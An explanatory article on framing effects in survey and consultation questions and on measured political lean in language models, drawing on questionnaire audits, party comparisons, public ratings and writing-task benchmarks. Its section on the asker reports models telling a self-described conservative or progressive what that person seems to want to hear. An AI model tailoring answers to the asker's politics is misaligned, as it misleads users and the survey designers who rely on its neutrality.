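# Political slant and narrow range in value questions written by language models

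## What is a framing of a value question, and why have a model write it?

A value question is one whose answer depends on what people care about as well as on facts. For example, whether the police should have more power to search people is a value question, while how many people they searched last year is a matter of fact. Governments, pollsters and companies ask the public such questions in surveys and consultations, and often treat the answers as a guide to policy.

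A framing is a way of putting a question that emphasizes some considerations, groups and words over others. A framing effect occurs when a change of framing changes people's answers although the underlying issue stays the same. Because every wording emphasizes something, some designers, the people who choose a question's wording, ask one question in many framings and combine the answers. Language models, which are computer programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, can write these framings in minutes. However, the framings may have a slant, which is a systematic tilt toward one political side, and a narrow range, which means that many different wordings express few distinct viewpoints.

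### Rewording a question and changing its emphasis

Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, distinguishes two things that people call framing. Equivalence framings give the same information in logically equivalent ways, such as "two-thirds of voters favour the policy" and "one-third of voters oppose it". Emphasis framings stress different aspects of an issue. For example, a question about homeless families can stress a child's right to a safe home or what emergency shelters cost the city. About nine in ten of the framings that researchers have tested in political communication experiments are emphasis framings.

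In the classic test of an equivalence framing, from 1941, the researcher Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and asked others whether it should forbid them. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* recounts that 75 percent would not allow the speeches, but only 54 percent would forbid them, even though the two answers are logically the same. One proposed explanation is that a ban seems more extreme to people, so they look for extra reasons before they endorse it. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, cite 36 repetitions in ten countries and seven languages that all showed the effect. It also matters outside surveys. In 2009, Swiss voters decided whether to ban the building of minarets, and the ballot could as easily have asked whether to allow it.

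Two logically equivalent wordings can carry different messages. Brugman notes that a speaker who mentions the two-thirds in favour but not the third against gives listeners a hint about the speaker's own view.

The standard example of framing by emphasis is American opinion on help for the poor. The General Social Survey, which has tracked US attitudes since 1972, asks whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on each of a series of public problems. It asks some respondents about "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". In the 2014 survey, according to AP-NORC's *Inequality* (2015), 62 percent said the country spent too little on assistance to the poor and 12 percent said it spent too much. On welfare, 19 percent said too little and 49 percent said too much.

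In polls by several organisations from 1968 to 1985, support for more help to the poor was on average 39 percentage points higher than support for more welfare. Smith looked for the reason in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987). A common theory held that "welfare" was a code word for race, but Smith found that racial attitudes predicted the answers to both wordings about equally well, so they could not explain the gap. People who opposed more welfare spending tended to feel overtaxed, while people who opposed more spending on the poor did not. Smith concluded that "welfare" makes people think of waste and bureaucracy, and that "poor" mostly does not. The two phrases may not cover exactly the same programmes, so the comparison is less clean than Rugg's, but it is closer to ordinary political argument, where each side picks the words that bring its own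 considerations to mind.

Changing a question's wording does not always change the answers. In June 2024 YouGov asked half of a sample of 1,105 US adults about "government welfare" and the other half about "government assistance", and found no significant difference. This may be because neither phrase mentions the poor. The effect of a wording can also vary by culture. In a US experiment from 1974, 65.8 percent of respondents said they would let an opponent of religion give a speech in their town, compared with 71.7 percent when the question included the phrase "the freedom to speak". Silber and colleagues repeated this with 23,370 people in eleven countries. Adding "freedom" raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. They attribute the pattern to how strongly each culture prizes freedom. A designer therefore cannot assume that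 a wording that is harmless in one country will be harmless in another.

*Real, But Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022) combined 138 experiments on political topics and found that framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behaviour. Surveys and consultations collect attitudes, so framing is still a concern for the people who design them.

### Why ask in several framings?

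Based on the welfare figures, Smith recommended using several measures of the same thing, since each wording captures a small slice of what people think. A politician who saw only the answers about "welfare" might cut public assistance and wrongly expect no protest, while an administrator who saw only the answers about "the poor" might overestimate public support for existing programmes.

The usual way to do this is to split the sample. In 1984 the General Social Survey gave each of three versions of its spending questions to a random third of respondents (Smith 2006). Because the groups are random, a large difference between their answers must come from the wording. The designer can then report the answers to each version separately, which shows how much opinion shifts with the wording. Decision-makers tend to want a single figure, and the designer can pool the answers to produce one that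 doesn't depend on any one wording.

A small team can write three versions of a question but not fifty, which makes a language model attractive. Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, name tight budgets and scarce experts as the standing obstacles to good questionnaires, and cite earlier work in which a model substantially shortened the time to launch a survey. With a model, the number of variants is no longer a constraint. For *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote 2,000 questions on contested US issues from a single prompt. The same model also labelled the wording of each question as left, right or neutral. The questions were meant to test other models, not to survey people, but the method would work just as well for a pollster.

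AAPOR (2026), the American pollsters' professional association, describes AI tools as increasingly common in questionnaire design. The National Academies' *Reimagining the Survey Development Process as an AI/Human Collaboration* foresees generative models proposing new wordings when test interviews reveal a problem.

The other reason to use a model is that it seems neutral. It belongs to no party and has no stake in the result, and its prose sounds measured. Respondents also seem to find its questions fair. When Adhikari and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o adapt a US climate survey for South Africa, 118 South Africans rated the new questions slightly clearer and slightly less biased than the originals.

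These ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because a reader who sees one question at a time can spot a loaded word but not a missing consideration. In the same study, GPT-4o also wrote a questionnaire on political trust and reviewed it after simulated test interviews, and one of its suggested revisions illustrates the problem. The draft asked respondents whether Congress acts in the best interests of citizens. GPT-4o flagged this as too vague and suggested that Congress "consistently prioritizes citizens' best interests over political agendas". The new wording is more specific, but it also changes the framing. It sets a stricter standard with "consistently" and introduces political agendas, which the draft had not mentioned, so a person could agree with the draft and reject the revision.

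Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, give another reason not to mistake a calm tone for balance. They passed texts through chains of 100 relays, with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash restating the important parts at each step. Texts that began with different levels of certainty, emotion and balance drifted toward one default style that was moderately confident, emotionally flat and analytical. When a text presented several viewpoints, the strong arguments survived, but weaker valid considerations dropped out. Human readers rated the final versions as more credible and polished than the originals, but less balanced. No survey designer would relay a question 100 times, so the size of the loss does not transfer to survey drafting, but the mismatch between polish and content may well do so.

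### How developers make a language model

Developers build a model in stages, and later stages can change what it writes. They first train a base model only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. A base model can continue almost any kind of writing, from a party leaflet to a legal brief, but it does not reliably follow instructions. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of good answers to requests. In the last stage, preference tuning, people or other models pick the better of several possible answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This training usually includes a penalty for changing the model too much from how it was at the start of the stage. The best-known method of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

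A designer who asks a finished model for a survey question without further instructions gets its default framing, which all of these stages have helped shape. The designer might also hope to test the model's framings by having the model answer them in place of human respondents, but early results were discouraging. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave nine models pairs of survey questions that differed in ways known to sway people, such as "forbid" against "not allow". No model consistently matched the human pattern. Compared with base models, the RLHF models reacted less to wording changes that sway people and more to typing errors, which don't.

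### What pooling does with a lopsided set

In an invented example, a designer wants to know whether people support a rule requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a powerful AI system. One framing stresses accidents and misuse, and 62 percent of the people who see it support the rule. Support is 50 percent under a framing about economic costs and benefits, and 41 percent under one about the government's power over what people may build.

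If every question in the set goes to the same number of people, the pooled result is

$$Y = \sum_f q(f)\, y(f)$$

where *q(f)* is the share of framings of type *f* in the set and *y(f)* is the support found under that type. With equal shares the pooled result is (62 + 50 + 41) / 3 = 51 percent. Now suppose that a model writes the questions, and that 70 percent of them turn out to be about accidents, 20 percent about the economy and 10 percent about government power. The result becomes 0.7 × 62 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 41 = 57.5 percent. Support has risen by 6.5 points and nobody has changed their mind. A bigger sample of respondents would not help, since it would only measure the 57.5 more precisely.

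A lopsided set of framings is harmless if support is the same under every framing, as in YouGov's comparison of "welfare" and "assistance", because the shares in the formula then don't affect the result.

Slant concerns which framings dominate the set. Range concerns how many there are, and it needs a measure of its own, since counting types would treat a framing that appears once in a thousand questions as equal to one that fills half the set. The effective number solves this. It is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

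$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_f q(f)\ln q(f)\right)$$

If three framings have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.80 and the effective number is about 2.2, so the set is about as diverse as one with 2.2 equally common framings. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of species in a habitat.

| Set of questions | Accidents | Economy | Government power | Pooled support | Effective number |
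|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 51.0% | 3.0 |
| Mostly accidents | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 57.5% | 2.2 |
| Mostly government power | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 44.9% | 2.2 |
| Economy only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 1.0 |

The two lopsided sets have the same range but opposite slants, and the choice between them decides whether the rule has majority support. The economy-only set would pass a check for slant, because its pooled figure is within a point of the equal-shares result, but it contains only one viewpoint. The question leaves out concerns about accidents and government power, and the designer never learns that support can range from 41 to 62 percent.

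### Framings that resemble each other

The effective number requires somebody to sort the questions into types first, and it treats any two types as wholly different. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposes a measure that avoids these problems by using a rule that gives each pair of questions a similarity, typically between 0 and 1. The table of similarities is divided by the number of questions so that its eigenvalues add up to one, and the Vendi Score is the exponential of the entropy of those eigenvalues. For *n* questions, the score is 1 if all of them are identical and *n* if they are fully dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). When questions are either identical or completely unlike, the score equals the ordinary effective number, a link that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) establishes in general form.

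In the invented example, ten questions split seven, two and one would again score 2.2. But if the accident and economy framings overlap a good deal, with a similarity of 0.8, and the government-power framing resembles neither, the score drops to about 1.7.

The measured range of framings depends on the similarity rule, which the user has to choose. A rule that compares wording would treat a question about "welfare" and one about "assistance to the poor" as nearly the same, since the rest of the sentence is identical, even though the answers differ by about 40 points. The same rule would count two paraphrases of one argument as different if they shared few words. A rule that measures the range of framings has to compare the considerations each question raises, which is harder to automate than comparing words.

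Equal shares are not a neutral baseline either, because the result depends on how the designer divides the framings. If the designer splits the accident framing into one about accidents and one about deliberate misuse, each with 62 percent support, equal shares over the four framings give 53.75 percent instead of 51, even though the public and the arguments are the same. A designer could instead weight framings by how often they occur in public debate, or by how many people find them important, and each rule would give a different pooled figure. Choosing a rule is a value judgement, and so is choosing which framings to include.

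## Do language models lean politically?

Most widely used language models lean left by American standards when they answer contested political questions without special instructions. The size of the lean depends heavily on the test, and Google's Gemini models score close to neutral on several tests. Researchers mainly measure the lean by giving models political questionnaires, comparing their answers with those of party supporters, asking members of the public to rate the answers, or sending models matching requests from opposite political sides. Most of this work concerns US politics. Nearly all of it tests how models answer questions, which is only indirect evidence of how they would write questions.

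### Political questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a quiz designed for people. A popular choice is the Political Compass Test, a website where users agree or disagree with 62 statements and are placed on an economic and a social scale. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, argue that it is not a scientific instrument. Its makers have published little about how they wrote or tested the statements, one statement is about astrology, and others use loaded wording that steers the answer.

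The test is also lopsided. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 statements where agreeing is the right-wing answer, 20 where it is the left-wing answer, and 6 that are not political. They scored mild agreement as +1 on a right-wing statement and −1 on a left-wing one, with strong agreement counting double. A person who mildly agreed with everything would therefore score

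$$\frac{36 - 20}{62} \approx +0.26$$

and land right of centre without having any consistent politics. Language models share this habit of agreeing, yet the six that Törnberg and Schimmel tested scored between −1.23 and −0.42 on the scale from −2 to +2. If anything, the flaw makes the models look less left-wing than a balanced test would.

Faulborn and colleagues use a formula in which blanket agreement cancels out:

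$$\text{lean} = \frac{(a_R - d_R) - (a_L - d_L)}{2}$$

Here *a* is the share of answers that agree and *d* the share that disagree, with *R* for right-wing statements and *L* for left-wing ones. A model that agrees with everything scores 0. A model scores (−0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.4, a clear left lean, if it agrees with 30 percent of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60 percent, while agreeing with 70 percent of left-wing statements and disagreeing with 20 percent.

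One study tested 11 models on 89 statements from the Political Compass and from the World Values Survey, which academics have used for decades. Each model answered each statement three times in each of 30 combinations of wording and instruction, giving 88,110 answers in all. Models tuned to follow instructions generally leaned further left than base models. The Political Compass exaggerated the lean of some models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The results often changed with the wording of the prompt.

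The order of a prompt can matter as well as its wording. An early study had ChatGPT say how the average Democrat and the average Republican would answer a set of questions, and found that its own answers matched the Democrat's. According to *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Colin Fraser then swapped the order in which the prompt mentioned the two parties, and the answers matched the Republican's most of the time. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) objects more generally that people rarely make a chatbot pick from a fixed list of answers, so a quiz reveals little about ordinary use.

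A model that leans one way on general principles may also not lean the same way on particular decisions. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) cites a finding by Barmettler (2026) that models' abstract positions did not predict how they voted on concrete referenda. Consultations usually ask about a specific rule or plan, so they are closer to referenda than to questions of general principle.

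### Comparison with party supporters

The people who write a questionnaire decide which answers count as left-wing. To avoid relying on their judgment, researchers can take questions from a real opinion survey and check whether a model's answers are closer to those of Democrats or of Republicans. Törnberg and Schimmel did this with 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. They measured closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of responses that would have to move to turn one set of responses into the other, multiplied by how far they would have to move along the list of answers.

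Suppose a question offers three answers, ordered from more regulation to less. Among Democrats, 60 percent pick the first, 30 percent the second and 10 percent the third. Among Republicans, the shares are 20, 30 and 50 percent. A model that picks the first answer is an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 steps from the Democrats and 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3 steps from the Republicans, so it counts as closer to the Democrats on this question.

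All six models were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63 percent of the Pew questions. On the 293 questions that divide the parties most, the share rose to between 75 and 82 percent. The models also scored left of centre on a third test, a 25-question Pew quiz that sorts people into political types. The Pew survey answers date from 2017 to 2021, so they don't reflect later shifts in what each party's supporters think.

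A single political score can hide extreme views on particular topics. A comparison of 31 models with US legislators, judges and voters found that the models' small overall preference for one party resulted from such views cancelling out. Someone who consults a model on one of those topics would get the extreme view, not the average. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also argue against a single left–right axis. In their tests, closed commercial models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models whose weights anyone can download.

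### How the answers change with the person asking

Models tend to adapt their answers to what the person asking seems to want, which is called sycophancy, so part of the measured lean could be a reaction to the tester. To test this, Törnberg and Schimmel varied who seemed to be asking. In April 2026 they put the 500 most partisan Pew questions, the Political Compass and the Pew quiz to GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, and DeepSeek-R1. Some prompts contained only the question, while others began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The questions and answer options stayed the same. Together with the first round of tests, the experiment produced 30,990 responses.

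| Person asking | Pew questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range over six models) | How often models guessed that the asker wanted the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

One sentence about a conservative Republican brought all six models closer to Republicans than to Democrats on most of the Pew questions. On the Political Compass, GPT-5 went from −1.07 to +0.47, and only GPT-4o stayed left of centre, at −0.50. Measured by distance, the average shift to the right was eight times as large as the average shift to the left produced by the sentence about a progressive Democrat.

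Some of this asymmetry is a ceiling effect, because a model that already picks the Democratic option on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the plain prompt was also less neutral than it looked. On the 30 most partisan questions, they had the models guess, before answering, which option the asker wanted to hear. With no description of the asker, 75 percent of the guesses were the Democratic option and 11 percent the Republican one. In a separate test the models described the likely asker, and 94 percent of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. On this account, the models answer a bare survey question as if the asker were an academic who expects a left-leaning answer.

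The guesses do not show whether a model leans left because it assumes people want left-leaning answers, or assumes this because it leans left itself. The models may also have treated the sentence about a conservative Republican as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift, but they doubt that it explains all of it, because the models that began furthest left moved furthest right, and they would expect a committed partisan to resist. But a model that followed the instruction would also have to move furthest if it started furthest away, so the pattern fits both explanations.

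Törnberg and Schimmel call the baseline lean real because it appears on all three instruments and on most of the questions that divide the parties. It also persists when the asker has no stated politics. A student doing civics homework got nearly the same answers as an asker without a description. An "ordinary American" and a retiree got answers slightly further right, but the shift was less than a tenth of that for the conservative Republican. But the lean depends on the asker, since the same model gives recognisably conservative answers to a declared conservative. A single score therefore describes how the model answers one kind of asker. A survey designer who requests questions without mentioning politics is close to the default asker, and the model may well treat the designer like the pollster described in the tests.

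### What readers see in the answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked 10,007 Americans to judge the political slant of answers from 24 models made by eight companies. The models answered questions on 30 contested topics, such as school vouchers, gun control and tariffs. Respondents compared anonymous answers in pairs and said whether one, both or neither was biased, and in which direction (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). This produced 180,126 assessments, about 18 per person.

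*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans saw a stronger one. The agreement between the parties is the study's best evidence, because Republican suspicion of technology companies can't easily explain it.

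OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. The models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises them as unbiased, came second. Respondents' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives results for two models on a scale where negative numbers mean a slant toward Democrats. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, with a left slant on 27 topics and none on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, with a left slant on six topics, a right slant on three and none on 21.

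Harrison describes one answer that respondents saw as left-leaning. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the United States should abolish the death penalty because every human life has value. The answer did not mention victims' families or the possibility of deterrence. Respondents may have noticed these omissions more easily because they saw two answers together.

In another arm of the experiment, the researchers told the models to take a neutral stance. Respondents saw less slant in the new answers and rated their quality higher. The change was largest among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. The neutral answers used words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance" more often. Some also changed in substance. For example, a Google model's answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides.

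The ratings do not separate these two changes, so part of the improvement may come from a more cautious tone. Survey questions have little room for words like "complex", so a designer who adds an instruction to be neutral may gain less than these respondents did. Hall also warns that neutral wording can favour the status quo, and that readers may see slant in a plain statement of fact. The second problem is limited here because the 30 topics are mostly about competing values.

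A later round covered the major models available by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that respondents again saw a noticeable left slant in all of them except Gemini, and that xAI's Grok was now the most slanted. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest in quality, above those that favoured their own side.

### The Washington Post test and its critics

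The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a June 2026 test in which the *Washington Post* put political questions to six chatbots and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The left-only share was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50 percent of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and gave arguments from both sides in 93 percent of its answers.

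The *Post*'s instructions limited each answer to 30 words, at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old. Few people use chatbots this way, and a model with 30 words has little room for a second argument. A critic reran the test on two of the models with the original instructions and got similar results, including 38 percent for Claude. The critic then removed the word limit, then all of the instructions, and finally the questions that do not really divide the parties, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. A question was kept only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

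| Test | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post*'s own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The instructions and the choice of questions therefore account for most of GPT-5.5's 80 percent and all of Claude's 43 percent. However, an answer can mention both sides and still favour one, so the critic had two newer models score the answers again for any preference. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5 percent of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's left-of-centre answers leaned only moderately, and the scorers placed 10.5 percent of all its answers solidly on the left.

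The 30-word limit makes the test a poor guide to everyday chatbot use but more relevant to survey drafting, where questions are normally that short. Anyone writing a question of that length has to choose which consideration to mention, and the *Post*'s figures suggest that a model in this position often picks a left-leaning one. The 80 percent figure does not transfer directly, because answering a question briefly is a different task from writing one.

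### Matching requests from opposite sides

AI companies mostly test whether a model treats the two sides alike. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic sent models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an essay in favour of Democratic health policy, and the other for an essay in favour of Republican health policy. A pair counts as even-handed if both replies are similarly helpful, deep and well supported. Anthropic separately measured how often replies acknowledged opposing views and how often the models refused.

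Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46 percent of its replies, and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent.

The comparison between companies is somewhat uneven. Anthropic ran its own models with the standing instructions used on its public website, which include directions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic says such instructions can noticeably change the result. A designer who uses Claude through its programming interface would not get them automatically.

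A model could score high on this test by writing equally good essays for both parties on request, and still favor left-leaning considerations when the request does not name a side. The scores offer some reassurance to a designer who asks for a left-wing and a right-wing version of a question, but they are weak evidence about how the model frames questions by default.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A model then graded the replies from 0 to 1 on five faults:

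- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

The highest bias scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Replies to neutral or mildly slanted prompts showed little or no bias. In a sample of real traffic, fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed any bias. OpenAI attributes this partly to how rarely people send politically slanted requests. The scores measure the amount of bias, not its direction, so they cannot show whether the models lean left.

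OpenAI also found that charged liberal prompts pulled replies away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Törnberg and Schimmel found by far the larger effect from a conservative asker, but they measured movement from a model's usual answer, while OpenAI measured distance from a balanced reply. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, too, the progressive asker generally left the models further from an even split between the parties than the conservative asker did. The two results are therefore compatible if the models' usual answers lean left.

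Hall's main objection to both evaluations is that the companies used their own models as judges. A model may miss a bias it shares, and in his research models' ratings of slant often differed from those of the public. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 percent. But the two models could share a bias, so their agreement does not answer the objection. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Sakhawat and colleagues found a different weakness when they had models classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only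 2.0 percent of far-right content.

### Differences between versions and tests

A measured lean can go out of date when a company updates its model. Nogueira and colleagues (2026), whose work Vasilyev summarises, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude political questions every week for 36 weeks. They found a small drift to the right, often when a new version came out, and more hedging over time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that changes in Washington had little effect on them, except for Grok.

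Results also vary most for Grok. Respondents in Hall's late-summer round placed it furthest left of all the models, while Anthropic's paired requests showed it to be among the most even-handed. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a May 2026 study by Forum AI sent more than 3,100 questions about news topics to four chatbots. When answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were biased, they leaned left, while Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). A month later, in the *Post*'s test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other chatbot but still gave left-leaning ones more often. These tests used different versions of Grok and different questions, so it is impossible to say how much of the variation comes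 from each.

Vasilyev tested how much chatbots' judgements change over time when the questions stay the same. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, five chatbot set-ups from Mistral, Google and Anthropic scored the same 40 actions of the last four US administrations from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. Every set-up gave the Obama and Biden administrations positive averages and both Trump administrations negative ones. The overall averages ran from +2.65 for Obama to −2.95 for Trump's second term. The prompt asked for judgements based on evidence, so the scores alone do not show how much of the gap reflects a political lean and how much reflects the actions themselves.

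The scores were fairly stable. When two different set-ups scored the same action on the same day, the scores had opposite signs in only about 4 percent of comparisons. For most set-ups, scores also changed less over a month than they did when switching to another chatbot. But Vasilyev also found three changes in the services that were barely visible or invisible on screen. For instance, on five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores, though its name stayed the same. A designer who checks a chatbot for slant one week may therefore be using a different system when drafting questions with it the next.

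## Does the lean show in what models write?

Language models often take a side when asked to write about a political issue, even if the prompt doesn't name one. On US issues, that side is usually closer to Democratic voters' views than to Republican voters' views. A Swedish test of newer models, published in September 2026, found a weaker and more mixed pattern. Writing tasks are closer to survey drafting than quizzes are, because the model has to compose a text and decide what to mention. But the largest studies measure which side a text takes, and a survey question normally takes no side. No study seems to have measured the political slant of model-written survey questions.

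### Stance and framing

A text's stance is the side it takes, and its framing is what it treats the issue as being about. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text in favour of harsher criminal sentences, which could emphasise victims, public order, the authority of the state or inequality without changing its stance.

A survey question normally has a framing but no stance. It can mention future victims or the cost of prisons and still let people answer yes or no. Stance is easier to measure than framing, because a reader can sort texts into for, against and neutral without first listing every possible framing. Stance is still relevant to survey questions, because a model writing in favour of a policy has to pick considerations that support it, and it may pick the same ones when it drafts a question.

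### IssueBench

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) tested what models write when ordinary users ask for help with a text. They started with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. GPT-4 picked out about 32,000 that touched on politics, and a clustering program grouped similar ones. The researchers drew 212 issues from these groups, such as the legalisation of marijuana. They first posted the work in 2025 and later added two models.

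The writing tasks came from the same messages. Four graduate students took the ones that asked for help with writing, replaced the topic with a blank and deleted any hint of a preferred side. They left spelling mistakes such as "poeem" in place. This produced 3,916 templates. The researchers then put each of the 212 issues into each template in three versions, neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad"), for a total of 2,490,576 prompts. They ran a sample of 636,000 on ten models, eight in November 2024 and Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-v3 in July 2025.

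Llama-3.1 70B, one of the ten models, labelled each text as only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or balanced, mostly against, only against, or a refusal. Its labels sometimes differed from human labels on "only" versus "mostly", but it almost never mistook a text in favour for one against.

Röttger and colleagues counted a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its texts got the same label. With neutral wording, every model had a clear tendency on more than 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. Its texts were mostly neutral on 69 of these and mostly took one side on the other 111.

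Some of this is unobjectionable, since 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. Even without those, GPT-4o-mini's texts favored one side on at least 86 issues. Nearly all its texts about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions were supportive, though Americans disagree on both. It stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion.

The wording of the issues probably explains part of this contrast. The five issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most supportive all name something a person could be for, such as "helping the homeless". Most of the five on which it was most neutral name an open topic, such as "the societal impact of AI". But wording can't explain all of it, because the models wrote mainly against the death penalty even though that issue, like abortion, was worded in terms of ethics.

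*Templated or fully Synthetic?* (2026) extended IssueBench to tasks other than writing assistance and found that prompts written entirely by a model gave more accurate estimates of stance than filled-in templates. The exact percentages in IssueBench therefore deserve less weight than the broad pattern.

### How the texts compare with voters' views

For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues found a matching yes-or-no question on iSideWith, a website where millions of people have recorded their political views. They gave each model and each party's voters a score:

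$$\text{score} = \text{share in favour} - \text{share against}$$

A score of +1 means all the texts or all the voters are in favour, and −1 means all are against. On average, the models were 0.27 points from Democratic voters and 0.77 points from Republican voters. They were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues.

On eight issues, the models went further than the voters of either party, mostly in a progressive direction. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, with a score of −0.04, while the models scored between −0.51 and −0.47.

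The comparison is flawed because a model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 and count as closer to whichever party's voters were more evenly divided. This can't explain the clearest cases, such as same-sex marriage, where the models scored between +0.91 and +0.95 and Republican voters scored −0.24. A more serious limit is that iSideWith's users are volunteers and the 20 issues are the ones that happened to match, so neither is a representative sample.

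### How similar the models are

The ten models had very similar tendencies, which matters for any plan to balance one model with another. Röttger and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares the entropy of two models' pooled labels with the average entropy of each model's own labels:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

Here *P* and *Q* are the two models' shares of each label on an issue, and *H* is the entropy, with logarithms to base 2. The result is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares that don't overlap. Averaged over all the issues, even the least similar pair of models scored below 0.03.

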